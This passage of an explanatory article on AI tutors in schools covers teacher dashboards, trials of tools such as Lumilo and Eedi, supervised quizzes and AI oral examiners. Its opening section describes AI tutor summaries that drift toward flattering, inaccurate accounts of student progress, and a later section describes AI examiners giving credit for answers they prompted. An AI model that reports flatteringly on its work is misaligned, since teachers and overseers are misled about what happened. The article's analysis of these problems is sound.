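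The company that makes an AI tutor often makes the summarizer too, which gives it a reason to prefer flattering summaries. "Now understands distribution" makes the tutor look more effective than "needed the tutor to supply the key step." Summaries can become flattering without the company intending it. Colleague AI plans to use teachers' ratings to improve its summaries, which is reasonable, but teachers can judge clarity much more easily than accuracy. If they rate summaries without reading the chats carefully, the company will end up with summaries that teachers like to read, whether or not they are accurate.

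A vendor can also raise its accuracy figure by choosing which chats to summarize. Suppose 93 of 140 summaries (66%) are accurate, but only 10 of the 40 summaries of the shortest chats are. If the vendor stops summarizing those 40 chats, the figure rises to 83%. Leaving out chats that contain too little evidence may be the right decision, but the remaining summaries are no better than before. A school should ask what share of chats the summaries cover as well as how accurate they are.

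Teachers' best defense is to read a few full chats each week, chosen at random, and compare them with the summaries. If a third of the summaries are flawed, a teacher who checks five has an 87% chance of finding at least one flawed summary. If only one in ten is flawed, her chance is 41%, so she would need to keep checking for several weeks. Random checks can catch careless or flattering summaries, but not a student who staged the conversation, because the summary would match the chat.

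## Do tools that inform teachers improve learning?

Some do. In randomized trials, students have learned more when software showed teachers who was stuck or how a class had done on its homework. The gains were modest, and most trials tested the information together with other help, such as support for students or coaching for teachers. There is also less evidence about these tools than about tools that students use themselves, which account for most papers in Stanford's SCALE review.

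### What a teacher can do with the information

Even an accurate session summary helps a student only if somebody acts on it. A teacher can do things that an AI tutor can't, such as reteach a topic to the whole class, pair two students or phone a parent. She also knows her students, so she can notice when an alert is misleading.

*Co-Designing a Real-Time Classroom Orchestration Tool to Support Teacher–AI Complementarity* (Holstein, McLaren and Aleven, 2019) describes an incident from a classroom pilot of Lumilo, a pair of smart glasses for teachers. The software flagged a student for overusing hints. The teacher thought this was out of character and went over to ask. The student was colorblind and couldn't tell the green that marked right answers from the red that marked wrong ones. The software had counted the hints correctly, but the teacher knew the student well enough to question what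 the count meant.

Teachers can also tell when to stop helping. In Eedi's pilot with Google, human tutors approved or edited the AI's messages before students saw them. According to *AI in Education #7*, a newsletter by one of Eedi's creators, the larger edits tended to come at the end of a chat, when the student had understood but the AI kept asking questions.

These examples show that teachers can use information well. It takes a trial to find out whether they usually do and whether students learn more as a result.

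### Glasses that show who is stuck

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed Lumilo, a pair of smart glasses for teachers, before language models reached classrooms. Students work on Lynnette, older tutoring software that guides them step by step through linear equations, while their teacher walks around wearing the glasses. A symbol that only the teacher can see floats over each student's head. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, describes a "Zzz" for a student who has done nothing for two minutes. A question mark means a student is stuck, and the teacher can select it to see the student's recent mistakes.

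Teachers seem to need this information. In an earlier study, four teachers working without the glasses all said they tried to give most of their time to the students they expected to struggle. But Holstein and his co-authors found no significant relationship between students' test scores and how much time the teacher gave them.

The main experiment involved 343 middle school students in 18 classes taught by eight teachers. The researchers randomly assigned each teacher's classes to one of three conditions (Holstein and Aleven, 2021, *Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education*).

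| Teacher's equipment | What the teacher could see |
|---|---|
| No glasses | Whatever she noticed while walking around |
| Glasses with the data switched off | Any student's screen, from across the room |
| Full Lumilo | Students' screens, alerts and details of their mistakes |

Students took 15-minute tests before and after working with Lynnette for two class sessions. Among the 286 students who were present throughout, those whose teachers had the full version learned the most.

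According to The Hechinger Report, more than half of the gain came from teachers wearing the glasses, even with the data switched off. If classes with full Lumilo improved by 10 points more than classes without glasses, more than five of those points would have come from the glasses alone, partly because students worked harder when they thought the teacher was watching. Without the group that had the data switched off, all 10 points would have appeared to come from the data.

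The rest of the gain probably came from how teachers spent their time. Teachers with the full version spent much more time with students who had scored low on the first test. Those students gained more than similar students in the other classes, and students who had scored high did about the same either way. A visit lasted about 24 seconds on average and often consisted of a question such as "So what should you do next?"

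The second test came right after the two sessions, so it didn't measure retention. *Sticky Help, Bounded Effects* (Jin, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that the gains last. It analyzed 1.4 million actions by 339 students using the math program MATHia, along with their teachers' records of whom they had helped. Students who got help learned more in that session, but the help didn't predict how well they learned in later ones. However, the teachers chose whom to help, and if they chose students who would otherwise have fallen further behind, the comparison would hide a lasting benefit.

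Jin and colleagues also found that teachers were more likely to help students they had already helped than other students who were struggling or idle to the same degree. Students who were idle session after session didn't get sustained attention. The researchers suggest that dashboards should show teachers which students they haven't visited.

### Homework reports

Homework reports reach teachers more slowly, usually in time for the next lesson. ASSISTments, an online tool, helps seventh graders with their math homework and sends their teachers reports on the results. Its trials also predate AI tutors built on language models.

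Roschelle (2016) reports on a randomized trial in 43 schools in Maine, a state that gave every seventh grader a laptop to take home. At the end of the year, students who used ASSISTments scored higher on a standardized math test than students whose schools kept their usual homework. Students who started out weak in math gained the most. Roschelle, Murphy and colleagues (2017) put the average effect at 0.18 SD in *How big is that?*

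A second trial took place in North Carolina. The Overdeck Family Foundation's *Long-Term Effects of an Online Math Tool on U.S. Adolescents’ Achievement* reports that the researchers paired 63 schools by their students' backgrounds and earlier scores, then randomly assigned schools to use ASSISTments or carry on as usual. Teachers had a practice year first. The pandemic closed the schools during the study year, 2019–20, so students weren't tested at the end of seventh grade. WestEd, the research organization that led the trial, tested them at the end of eighth grade instead. Those who had used ASSISTments were still 0.1 SD ahead.

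In *Technology-Based Support Shows Promising Long-Term Impact on Math Learning* (2025), the What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education research for the U.S. government, concluded that the trial met its standards without reservations. Few trials of AI tutors have tested students more than a few weeks after the tutoring ended, so a gain that lasted a year is impressive. The gain was 0.18 SD in the first trial and 0.1 SD in the second, but the trials tested different students and the pandemic interrupted the second, so the drop doesn't show that nearly half of the gain faded.

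Neither trial shows that the reports caused the gain, because students also got homework help from the software and the teachers in North Carolina got training and coaching. SRI evaluated the Maine trial, and its *ASSISTments Efficacy & Replication Studies* says that teachers used the tool to adapt their teaching to students' needs, but that it was unclear whether this explained the better scores. A school that used only the reports might not get the same result.

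### Eedi's two homework trials

Eedi has tested its homework platform in two randomized trials, and it thinks the results differed because of what teachers did with the information. The first trial, which had an outside evaluator, involved students aged 11 and 12 in 20 British schools. The control group was a demanding comparison because 89% of its teachers also used educational software. After six months there was no clear difference between the groups, so a trial that ended then would have missed the later gains. The students using Eedi were 0.17 SD ahead after 12 months and 0.46 SD ahead after 18 months, before the gap settled at around 0.30 SD.

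Eedi also advertises a first-year gain of 0.34 SD for students who answered at least 120 questions. About 49% of students did so, and 0.34 is roughly the average effect divided by that share (0.17 / 0.49). Like the similar estimate for Khan Academy in Tennessee, it is too high if the other students also gained.

The second trial found a smaller effect that wasn't statistically significant. In the successful trial, according to Eedi's newsletter, teachers used the homework results in class, for instance by starting the next lesson with the question most students had got wrong. In the second trial, only 33% of teachers used Eedi in class. Most of the others set the homework and did nothing more with it.

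This explanation is plausible. If 20 of 28 students miss the same question, spending five minutes on it in the next lesson could help all 20, and teachers can't act on results they don't look at. But the evaluators randomly assigned which schools or classes used Eedi, not which teachers used the results in class. Teachers who used them may have been better organized or had more time, and their students might have done well with any homework. Eedi also offered the explanation after seeing the trial's results.

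The two trials' results may be consistent. Suppose the second trial found a gain of 0.08 SD, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.20. That result wouldn't be statistically significant, but the interval would include the first trial's gain of 0.17 SD, so chance could explain the whole difference.

To test the explanation, researchers could give every class the same homework and randomly choose which teachers see the results. The Harvard-led trial of Eedi in 28 British schools, which J-PAL supports, comes close but won't do this. According to its entry in the American Economic Association's registry of trials, teachers in the Eedi group get emails with insights from the platform and teaching tips during the 2026–27 school year. Because all of them get the emails, and their students also get an AI tutor and can ask for a human one, the trial can show whether the whole package works but not whether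 the emails help.

The study may also miss a modest benefit. The researchers expect an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.17 to 0.24 SD, depending on their assumptions, so a gain as large as the one Eedi's first trial found after a year could easily fail to reach significance.

### Advice for human tutors

When a student makes a mistake in a text chat, Tutor CoPilot lets the human tutor press a button to get three suggested replies from a language model. The tutor can edit them, ask for others or ignore them. Langreo (2024), in *What Happens When an AI Assistant Helps the Tutor*, interviewed Susanna Loeb, one of the Stanford researchers behind the tool. She said that when the researchers asked ChatGPT how an expert would respond to a student who thought 10 − 7 was 5, it just gave the right answer. They then studied how experienced teachers respond to mistakes and wrote those strategies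 into the model's instructions.

Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) randomly gave Tutor CoPilot to about half of 783 tutors, who taught 1,013 students in grades 3 to 6 over seven weeks in spring 2024. Each lesson had an exit ticket, a short test that students had to pass before moving on. Students passed it in 66% of sessions with tutors who had the tool, compared with 62% of sessions with tutors who didn't. The difference was largest among the tutors the company had rated lowest, whose students passed in 65% of sessions with the tool and 56% without it. Tutors with the tool were also more likely to ask students to explain their thinking and less likely to offer general praise.

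The improvement is cheap, at an estimated $20 per tutor per year, and could be larger if tutors used the tool more. Wang and colleagues estimate that using it raised the pass rate by 14 points. If it helped only when tutors pressed the button, the overall 4-point gain implies that they pressed it in about 29% (4/14) of sessions.

The researchers originally planned to judge the tool by students' scores on the end-of-year MAP math test, but the scores showed no significant gain. Students met different tutors from one session to the next, so most had some sessions with the tool and some without, which made a difference hard to detect. But the researchers roughly estimate that even a full year with the tool would add only 0.024 SD, too little for a school to notice. In Eedi's larger trial, tutoring also raised results right after the help but not on a broad test.

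Tutor CoPilot is now older technology. Some tutors found its suggestions "too smart" for children, and a newer model would probably do better. But it wouldn't help in sessions where the tutor never presses the button.

More recent work has used data to decide which students human tutors should approach. In *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles*, tutors checked in regularly on students who had scored below the median on last year's state test and helped the others only when asked. The students tutors approached grew somewhat more on MAP (p = 0.065). For students near the median, the two approaches worked about equally well. The study wasn't randomized, but it suggests that a single test score schools already have can be enough to direct help.

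### What a dashboard leaves out

Rachel Thomas, who helped build the AI teaching community fast.ai, homeschools her daughter partly with online resources. In *I Don't Want a Learning Dashboard for My Child* (2026), she recalls a meeting with an education entrepreneur where another parent asked for a dashboard of children's proficiency in different areas. Thomas and her husband didn't want one, although both have built careers in data and machine learning.

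She argues that measuring learning in detail encourages schools to break subjects into small skills that are easy to test. She writes that in the most popular American language arts curricula, children in grades 3 to 6 go a year without reading a complete novel. Instead, they practice skills such as finding the main idea in short passages. Between 2012 and 2022, the share of 13-year-olds who read for fun almost every day fell from 27% to 14%.

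Thomas also thinks people neglect what they can't measure. She cares most about whether her daughter can become absorbed in a novel or a coding project, and about her daughter's relationships with friends and tutors. She grew up in Texas, where her brother's school canceled art, music and gym classes to make time for multiple-choice practice. She thinks AI makes the problem worse because it is so effective at raising whatever number people choose.

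The Texas example fits the research on test preparation and Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which strong rewards for one task draw effort away from the others. The reading figures are weaker evidence because children also spent more time on their phones over those years, so the curriculum may not be the cause. Most of her examples involve tests that put pressure on schools, whereas a teacher can use a dashboard with no reward attached. In the Lumilo experiment, the data even increased some students' contact with their teacher.

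None of this answers her main objection, though. The trials measured math scores, so they can't show whether students became more curious or more willing to get absorbed in a book. In the Tutor CoPilot trial, students were no more likely to think their tutor cared how well they did in math.

A parent teaching one child can see what the child knows by sitting next to them, but a teacher with 120 students can't do that. This is a good reason to use a dashboard for a well-defined skill such as solving linear equations, but a much weaker reason to score a child's reading of a novel.

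### Teachers' time

Every new tool takes time to learn and to check. *Practitioner Voices Summit* (Demszky, Mah and Higgins, 2026) describes a two-day meeting in June 2025 at which 61 American math educators wrote more than 200 criteria of their own for judging AI tools, many of them about whether a tool was practical. Most participants were open to AI, but one said that it "kind of breathes down all of our backs."

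A tool can save time on each task and still add to a teacher's work. A teacher with five classes who spends 10 minutes a day on each class's dashboard would spend 150 hours on them over a 180-day school year. If she only looked up the question that most students got wrong, and that took two minutes per class, she would spend 30 hours.

Information can also make the job more stressful. When teachers tried Lumilo in a simulated class, they became more aware of how many students were struggling and how few they could reach. They asked for a setting to reduce the number of alerts in a difficult class. In earlier interviews, teachers had complained that reports from other software mostly contained things they already knew.

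The experiments suggest that a useful tool needn't take much time. Lumilo worked with teacher visits of about 24 seconds, and tutors clicked on Tutor CoPilot about once per session on average. But the Lumilo experiment covered only two sessions per class, so it doesn't show how much work the tool would add over a year. A school can find out by asking a few teachers to time themselves during a pilot.

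### Students who feel watched

Much of the gain from Lumilo seems to have come from students feeling watched, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use dashboards without creating that feeling. Holstein told The Hechinger Report that he expected this part of the gain to fade as the novelty wore off. He also warned against using the study to justify monitoring students more, since he doesn't want them to feel that their teacher is policing them.

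Some students worried about being watched. One said at the start of a class that the researcher was going to let the teacher "spy on us," but later got help without asking and said, "It was awesome how [the teacher] just knew when I needed help." Others wanted more private contact with the teacher. One typed secret messages to the teacher into the box meant for equations.

The data improved learning beyond the effect of the glasses alone, so a school can benefit from it without making students feel watched. It can limit the harm by showing alerts only to the teacher and treating them as a reason to ask a question. If the colorblind student's teacher had treated the alert as proof of misbehavior, she would have punished a student for needing help. Teachers in the Lumilo study wanted the rule behind any misuse alert to be simple enough to explain to the student. One also suggested letting students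 see and contest the software's conclusions about them.

### From informing teachers to ranking them

A tool that records what students do usually records something about the teacher too. The Lumilo glasses can log where the teacher stands, where she looks and what she selects. The researchers used such data to show that the glasses changed whom teachers helped. A district could use the same kind of data to rank teachers by how many minutes they spend with struggling students.

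Ranking teachers by the attention they give students would soon mean little, because teachers could fake the measure. Lumilo's developers counted a teacher as attending to a student when she was within four feet and no other student was closer. A teacher who knew she was evaluated this way could stand next to students with question marks over their heads while answering email. In the MATHia study, teachers entered their visits themselves, which would be even easier to fake. Ranking teachers by their students' results would instead penalize those whose students started out behind.

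The closest evidence about this risk comes from test scores. Pressure to raise them led to coaching and some cheating, and Thomas adds that schools fired honest teachers whose students' scores looked poor next to the scores of cheaters. The best protection is probably to decide in advance who can see the data. A district's contract with the vendor can require that records about individual teachers go only to those teachers. The district can still judge the tool by comparing the average results of classes that do and don't use it.

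### Which features matter

Researchers have mostly tested whole tools, so the evidence for any particular feature is indirect. That evidence favors tools that show teachers a few things soon enough to act on them.

Teachers can't respond to everything on a crowded screen. In Jin and colleagues' interviews, nine math teachers gave top priority to students who were idle or misusing the software. They liked knowing who was doing well but rarely acted on it, so a designer could leave that information out or make it less prominent.

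Each item should also lead to a decision. Lumilo's designers asked teachers what they would do with each display, and teachers often changed their minds about ones they had liked. A school can ask the same question during a sales demonstration. For example, a teacher can plan the start of the next lesson from a report that eleven students missed question 4, but not from an engagement score of 73.

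Teachers also want to decide for themselves whom to help. They rejected the idea of software that would tell them to move on to another student, although some later asked for suggestions about which student to help and how to start the conversation. For the same reason, they need to be able to check an alert. Lumilo showed examples of students' actual mistakes next to each diagnosis, and teachers often used these examples to question the diagnosis. A session summary can provide similar evidence by citing lines of the chat.

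Two experiments with a new version of the glasses should provide more direct evidence. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Effects of Mixed-Reality, Real-Time Analytics Teacher Tools on Teachers and Student Learning* (2024) describes a project that runs until June 2027 and involves about 60 middle school classes. One experiment will compare live data with data that doesn't update during the lesson. The other will test whether it is useful to add advice about which students to help and how. The researchers also plan to measure students' sense of belonging and confidence in math, which would begin to cover what Thomas says dashboards leave out.

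## How can a teacher find out what a student can do alone?

The most direct way is to give the student new problems about a week later, in a supervised room without AI. A teacher can't do this for every skill, so she has to choose among checks that differ in how long they take and what they measure. The times in this table are rough estimates for a class of 28.

| Check | What it can show | Time | How students can beat it |
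|---|---|---|---|
| Short supervised quiz | What they can do alone now | 10 minutes of class, 15 of marking | Hidden device, or questions passed on by an earlier class |
| Similar quiz a week later | What has lasted | The same again | Cramming the night before |
| Changed problem | Whether they can use the skill elsewhere | 5 minutes of class, slower marking | Drilling the likely variations |
| Oral explanation | Whether they know why a step works | 2 hours 20 minutes, at 5 minutes each | Rehearsing an explanation |
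| Watching work in class | How they start and where they stop | One lesson, under 90 seconds each | Looking busy, copying a neighbor |

### A short quiz without AI

Exam results from a mathematical economics course at Brown University show how much supervised and unsupervised scores can differ. In spring 2026, after a deadly shooting on campus, Roberto Serrano let his students take their exams at home for the first time. Svrluga (2026), in *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating, so he decided to fight back*, reports that the midterm average was 96, up from the 60s to 80s in earlier years. Many students solved one problem by the same convoluted method that ChatGPT produced.

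Serrano then moved the final exam into a supervised room, and the average fell to 48. *Scores Fell 50% When College Professor Made Students Take In-Person Final* (Austin, 2026), a summary of reporting by Ars Technica, says that 18 students dropped the course and nine others missed the final. Twenty-two of those 27 students had perfect midterm scores, compared with about 18 of the other 59.

The drop from 96 to 48 isn't an exact measure of how much AI had helped. The final was a different exam, and the take-home format seems to have attracted a different group of students, since enrollment rose from at most 30 to 86. But a harder exam wouldn't explain why the students with perfect scores were much more likely to leave.

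A short supervised test can be a useful check of what a student can do alone, and it can be much shorter than a final exam. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (Akbar, Challen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an online workshop where about 70 computing educators compared their approaches. When AI made it impossible to judge a skill from homework, several of them tested that skill under supervision. One had students type their answers on laptops in a controlled room so that software could mark them. Participants who had tried AI detectors reported many false positives. These are teachers' opinions, and nobody at the workshop measured whether the new tests worked better.

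Supervision doesn't stop all cheating. Svrluga mentions calculators with hidden cameras. These are harder to use in a ten-minute quiz, and students have less reason to use them if the quiz counts for little.

In Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026), a university provost argues that in-person exams test students' skills poorly. This objection is strong for a course about planning a large project, which nobody can do in an hour without materials, but much weaker for solving equations.

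### Waiting a week and changing the problem

A 2006 experiment by Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke shows why the delay before a test matters. Students who reread a text remembered more of it five minutes later than students who had practiced recalling it, but a week later the recall group remembered more. A teacher who tested only on the first day would have wrongly concluded that rereading worked better.

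*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) sets out three conditions for measuring what people keep from working with an AI. The test has to exclude the AI and anything equivalent to it, use new material and come after a delay. Trattner wrote this protocol for fact-checking and hasn't validated it, but the conditions apply equally well to homework.

The delayed quiz needs new questions because students may remember the old answers. The new questions might be easier or harder, which would look like learning or forgetting. To avoid this, the teacher can write two versions, give half the class version A first and version B a week later, and reverse the order for the other half. Any difference in difficulty then cancels out in the class average.

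Taking the first quiz is also practice, as the 2006 experiment suggests, so the class will probably do better a week later than it would have without that quiz. The time spent on the quiz still helps students learn, but the second result reflects both the tutoring and the first quiz.

A teacher can test whether students can transfer a method to a new situation by changing the problem. Suppose students have practiced equations such as 5 − 2(x − 3) = 1, from the algebra chat in the section on session summaries. The teacher could ask, "A tank holds 50 liters. After the first 3 minutes, it loses 4 liters a minute. When will it hold 30 liters?" The equation is 50 − 4(t − 3) = 30, and the answer is 8 minutes.

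A student can get 8 without the equation. The tank has to lose 20 liters, which takes 5 minutes, and 5 + 3 = 8. This is good reasoning, but it doesn't show that the student can distribute a negative number. The teacher has to decide what she wants to find out before she writes the question.

### Starting with the claim

Evidence-centered design is a procedure for making that decision. Robert Mislevy and his colleagues began developing it at Educational Testing Service in the late 1990s. The designer works through the three parts of assessment that the National Research Council describes in a set order, starting with the claim about the student, then deciding what behavior would support it, and only then writing a task to bring out that behavior. Teachers often begin with the task, because they have a worksheet or the tutor offers a quiz.

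For the algebra class, the steps might look like this:

1. **Claim:** The student can solve equations that require distributing a negative number, without help, a week after practicing.
2. **Behavior:** The student gets the sign of both terms right and reaches the correct solution. A student who has the usual misunderstanding gets the second sign wrong each time, while a careless student gets it wrong occasionally.
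3. **Task:** Five equations in which the sign mistake leads to a different, recognizable answer.

| Equation | Correct answer | Answer with the sign mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 9 − 2(x − 4) = 3 | 7 | −1 |
| 10 − 3(x − 1) = 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 − 5(x − 2) = 9 | 1 | −3 |
| 8 − 4(x − 3) = 0 | 5 | −1 |
| 6 − 2(x − 5) = 12 | 2 | −8 |

The third column makes the quiz more useful than its score alone. A student who answers −1, 1, −3, −1 and 2 gets one right and makes the same mistake on the other four, so the teacher knows what to reteach. If another student gets one right and leaves the rest blank, the score is the same, but the teacher learns much less from the answers.

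How much evidence a teacher needs also depends on what she wants to claim about the student. *AI to Learn 2.0* (Shintani, 2026) proposes a ladder of evidence, though nobody has yet tested it. The weakest evidence on the ladder is a student's own report that he understands. A successful explanation of the main reasoning ranks higher and may be enough for a low-stakes check. Solving a new problem under controlled conditions ranks higher still.

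### Five questions for a class of 28

Suppose the 28 students got 92% of their practice problems right with the tutor. A week later they answer the five questions above on paper, without AI, and get 84 of the 140 answers right, or 60%. How far can the teacher trust the 60%?

If a student would get 60% of all such questions right, her true success rate is 60%, but she can't get exactly 60% on every quiz. The typical distance between score and true rate, known as the standard error, is:

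standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the true rate and n is the number of answers. The formula treats the answers as independent, so for a given p, getting one question right doesn't make the next more likely to be right.

| | Answers | Standard error at a true rate of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| One student, 5 questions | 5 | 22 percentage points |
| One student, 20 questions | 20 | 11 percentage points |
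| Whole class, 5 questions each | 140 | 4 percentage points |

The class's true rate is probably within two standard errors of 60%, so between about 52% and 68%. The teacher can safely conclude that her students do much worse alone a week later than they did with the tutor.

She can't conclude that the tutor failed. If the class could solve only 30% of such equations before the unit, it has learned a good deal. She also doesn't know how much of the drop from 92% came from losing the tutor's help and how much from forgetting. She could randomly choose 14 students to take the quiz on the day of the practice and the other 14 to take it a week later. Each group would give 70 answers, and the standard error of the difference would be about 8 points, so she could notice a 20-point loss over the week but not a 10-point one.

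To judge the tutor itself, a teacher would need to compare its users with students who practiced the same skill without it. Trattner recommends comparing a tutor's users with both people who practice without AI and people who get no extra practice.

The 4-point figure also understates the error, because all 28 students answered the same five questions. If one of them was unusually hard, it lowered everyone's score. If the difficulty of such questions varies with a standard deviation of 15 points, the choice of five questions adds an error of about 7 points to the class average, and testing more students would not reduce it. Giving students different sets of questions would remove most of this error.

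A teacher can learn very little about one student from five questions. If all 28 students had a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, she should still expect about two perfect scores and two or three students with none or one right. She might praise the high scorers and worry about the low scorers, although they know the same amount.

A student who gets three out of five questions right could have a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. A pass mark doesn't help much with so few questions. If the teacher requires four out of five, a student with a true success rate of 60% passes about a third of the time. If she requires 16 out of 20, the same student passes only 5% of the time.

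The formula for luck from the section on Goodhart's law gives a more reasonable estimate for each student. Suppose students' true rates vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 20 points. The five-question quiz then has a reliability of 0.5, and a 20-question quiz has a reliability of 0.8. For a student who got one out of five:

expected true rate = 60 + 0.5 × (20 − 60) = 40%

The teacher shouldn't record that this student can do only 20% of the material, and certainly shouldn't use the quiz for a grade. She can use it to decide to talk to this student first tomorrow. If the student turns out not to need help, the conversation will take only two minutes. Four such quizzes over a term would give her 20 answers per student, although the students would hopefully improve between quizzes, so the answers wouldn't all reflect the same ability.

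### Asking for an explanation

Unlike a written quiz, an oral exam lets the teacher ask a follow-up question when an answer is unclear. If a student says that "two minuses make a plus," the teacher can ask why, or ask what would happen with 5 − 2(x + 3).

Oral exams take a lot of time. In *What I Learned from Giving 71 Oral Exams in 12 Days* (Linn, 2026), the instructor averaged about six exams a day. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) cites a report of 20 hours spent examining 40 students. At that rate, a class of 28 would take 14 hours. A school teacher could instead talk to four students a week for five minutes each and reach the whole class in seven weeks.

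Examiners also disagree. Challen and Zilles cite a study of clinical exams for doctors in the UK, in which differences in examiners' strictness changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results. In another study, 28 people graded programming assignments with the same rubric, and their reliability was close to zero. A script makes oral exams more consistent, but examiners who follow one closely have less room for follow-up questions.

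Students seem to mind defending their work aloud less than one might expect. *The Gen Z stare meets the mysterious perfect homework assignment* (Gecker, 2026) describes Chris Schaffer's biomedical class at Cornell University, where students do this with no laptop, chatbot, pen or paper. Several told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that they were nervous at first but came to prefer it. One said it is much harder to look people in the eye and admit that you don't know something, which made her want to study.

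In an oral assessment, students who speak well can score higher without understanding more. Wright and Ji (2026), in *AI has universities talking about oral assessment*, warn that universities may end up rewarding a speaking skill they haven't taught. Hurst (2026), in *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn't competence*, notes that marking fluency penalizes students who stammer. Under evidence-centered design, fluency shouldn't count toward the score because it isn't part of the claim about what the student understands.

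Educators in Akbar and colleagues' workshop had seen oral exams misjudge students in two ways. Some students who couldn't have produced the work themselves had studied an AI's version carefully enough to explain it. Others had done the work but faltered when asked what would happen if one thing changed. A teacher can reduce both errors by asking the student to solve one new problem on paper before explaining it.

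### When an AI conducts the exam

If the main obstacle to oral exams is the examiner's time, an AI examiner could make them practical. Two universities tried AI examiners in 2025 and 2026. Neither ran a controlled experiment, but both reported in detail what happened.

In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026) used a voice AI to give spoken final exams to 73 undergraduates over two terms of a course on AI products at New York University. The AI asked each student about their own project and then about a case from the course. Exams averaged 22 minutes in the first term and 30 in the second. Grading cost less than a dollar per exam, on top of a $99-a-month subscription for the voice software. Without the subscription's free minutes, a 30-minute exam would cost about $3.40. Writing a new exam and rubric took four to eight hours.

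Three AI models from different companies graded each transcript on five qualities, then read one another's assessments and could revise their own. In the first term, all three gave the same score on 29% of the ratings before this exchange and 74% afterwards. In the second term, agreement rose from 49% to 86%.

The increase in agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because graders who read one another's scores may move toward them even if those scores are wrong. Ipeirotis and Rizakos can't rule this out. In a check on the first 36 exams, the instructor's own grades were closest to the most lenient model's, but he accepted most of the lower scores after reading the evidence for them. Nobody has compared the AI's grades with grades from experts who hadn't seen the AI's.

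The conversation had problems too. In the first term, the AI asked several questions at once in 31% of its questioning turns. The researchers added a program to catch this, and the figure fell to 11%. The AI also interrupted students who had paused to think by asking whether they were still there. Its voice was cloned from a professor's conference speech, and one student advised making it less mean.

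In a first-term survey, about 70% of respondents thought the exam tested their real understanding, and 83% found it more stressful than a written exam. After the fixes, 66% thought it tested understanding and 63% found it more stressful. Just over half preferred written exams in both terms. Some students with anxiety found the AI less stressful than typical exams, while one international student struggled to put ideas into English under pressure.

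Challen and Zilles ran typed exams at the University of Illinois using two AI agents. One interviews the student, and the other holds the rubric, tracks what the student has shown and tells the interviewer what to ask next. The interviewer never sees the answers, so a student can't get it to reveal them. To test the system, the researchers had language models play students of varying ability. Language models can't convincingly feign ignorance of material they were trained on, so the researchers invented a scientific method and examined the simulated students on it.

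Eleven students in a course on AI then completed 41 attempts, mostly as voluntary practice. The median attempt cost 27 cents. The live AI gave its top grade to 20 of the 40 attempts it graded. After the term, a second AI read the complete transcripts and gave the top grade to two attempts. When the researchers had the live grading model regrade the exams from the complete transcripts, its new grades matched its original ones only about a third of the time.

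The main cause, which also appeared in the six-line algebra chat, was that the live AI gave credit for ideas that its own detailed questions had drawn out. A student who can name the parts of an experiment only after the examiner asks about each part knows less than one who names them unprompted, and a grader has to read the whole conversation to tell the difference. Human graders also found this hard. The two researchers agreed exactly on six of ten transcripts, and the two AI re-readings agreed on seven.

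How easily students can cheat depends on where they take the exam. At New York University, students took it at home and recorded themselves. Ipeirotis and Rizakos reasonably argue that a student who rehearses until he can answer any follow-up question has learned the material, but they accept that they can't fully prevent a second AI from feeding a student answers through an earpiece. Challen and Zilles ran one exam on locked-down university computers with a proctor. They want unsupervised conversations to be practice and supervised ones to count for credit.

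AI oral exams may be more useful for practice than for grading. The Reboot Foundation describes Socratic Mind, a tool that questions students and asks them to defend their answers. About 2,000 Georgia Tech students tried it in 2025, and a study of that trial found that those who used it learned more. This supports questioning students, but it doesn't show that an AI can grade them accurately.

### Watching students work

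Teachers have long learned about students by walking around the room. They can see a student start an equation, stop at the bracket and look at a neighbor's page, none of which would appear in a finished answer. Some workshop participants now have students watch lectures at home and do assignments in class under supervision, because assignments are the work that AI makes hardest to trust.

But the teacher gets little evidence about each student. In a 40-minute lesson with 28 students, she has less than 90 seconds for each, perhaps enough to see one or two steps. The MATHia study found that teachers returned to students they had already helped, so some students may go a week without anyone looking at their work. If the teacher works from a list of names, she can watch six students closely in each lesson, write down what they did without help, and get through the class in a week.

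Students can look busy when a teacher comes near, and the Lumilo study suggests that being watched makes them work harder. So observation shows what a student can do with some effort, which may differ from what the student does at home.

### Keeping the checks honest

The protections against Goodhart's law described earlier apply to these checks too, starting with low stakes. Richard Borcherds, a mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley, now gives credit for homework handed in on time, whether or not the answers are right. Grading for correctness "penalizes students for honesty," he says in *Berkley Professor stops grading homework over AI* (Greenwood, 2026). He also calls his method "not a very good system." It removes a reason to use AI but doesn't show him what students know, so it needs a supervised quiz alongside it. A little credit for a serious attempt at the quiz may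 be enough to make students try.

Fresh questions and random sampling, which protected the test in the 100-skill course, also work for a weekly quiz. If a unit has 12 skills, the teacher can draw three each week without announcing which, much as ALEKS assigns one placement question in 30 at random. A die or a spreadsheet is more reliable for this than a chatbot. When Ipeirotis and Rizakos told their AI examiner to pick one of eight cases at random, it chose the same one in six of the first seven exams. Students who heard about this could have prepared that case.

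Using several kinds of evidence also helps a teacher avoid honest mistakes about what a student can do. If he does well on practice problems with the tutor but badly on two quizzes, he probably needs the tutor's help to solve the problems. But if he can also explain the method well and solve a problem while the teacher watches, time pressure or nerves may have lowered his quiz scores.

Finally, schools should keep the checks that guide teaching separate from those that judge teachers, schools or products. A teacher has a reason to make her quiz easier if she knows the district will compare her results with another class's. A district that wants to judge an AI tutor needs its own test, similar to an audit test, but it doesn't need a score for each student. It can give each student five questions drawn at random from a pool of 60. The average for a few hundred students would be precise, but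 each student's result would be too uncertain to be worth rewarding, so there would be little reason to cheat.

### Bellwether's framework and its critic

Before buying an AI tutor, a school or district also has to decide which results to collect. Bellwether's *Measuring Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2025), a report from an American education nonprofit, recommends using a logic model, a plan that connects what a school puts in with what it hopes to get out. Inputs are the money and staff, and activities are what people do with the tool. Outputs are immediate results, such as the minutes students spent with a math tutor. Outcomes are the changes the school wanted, such as better numerical fluency.

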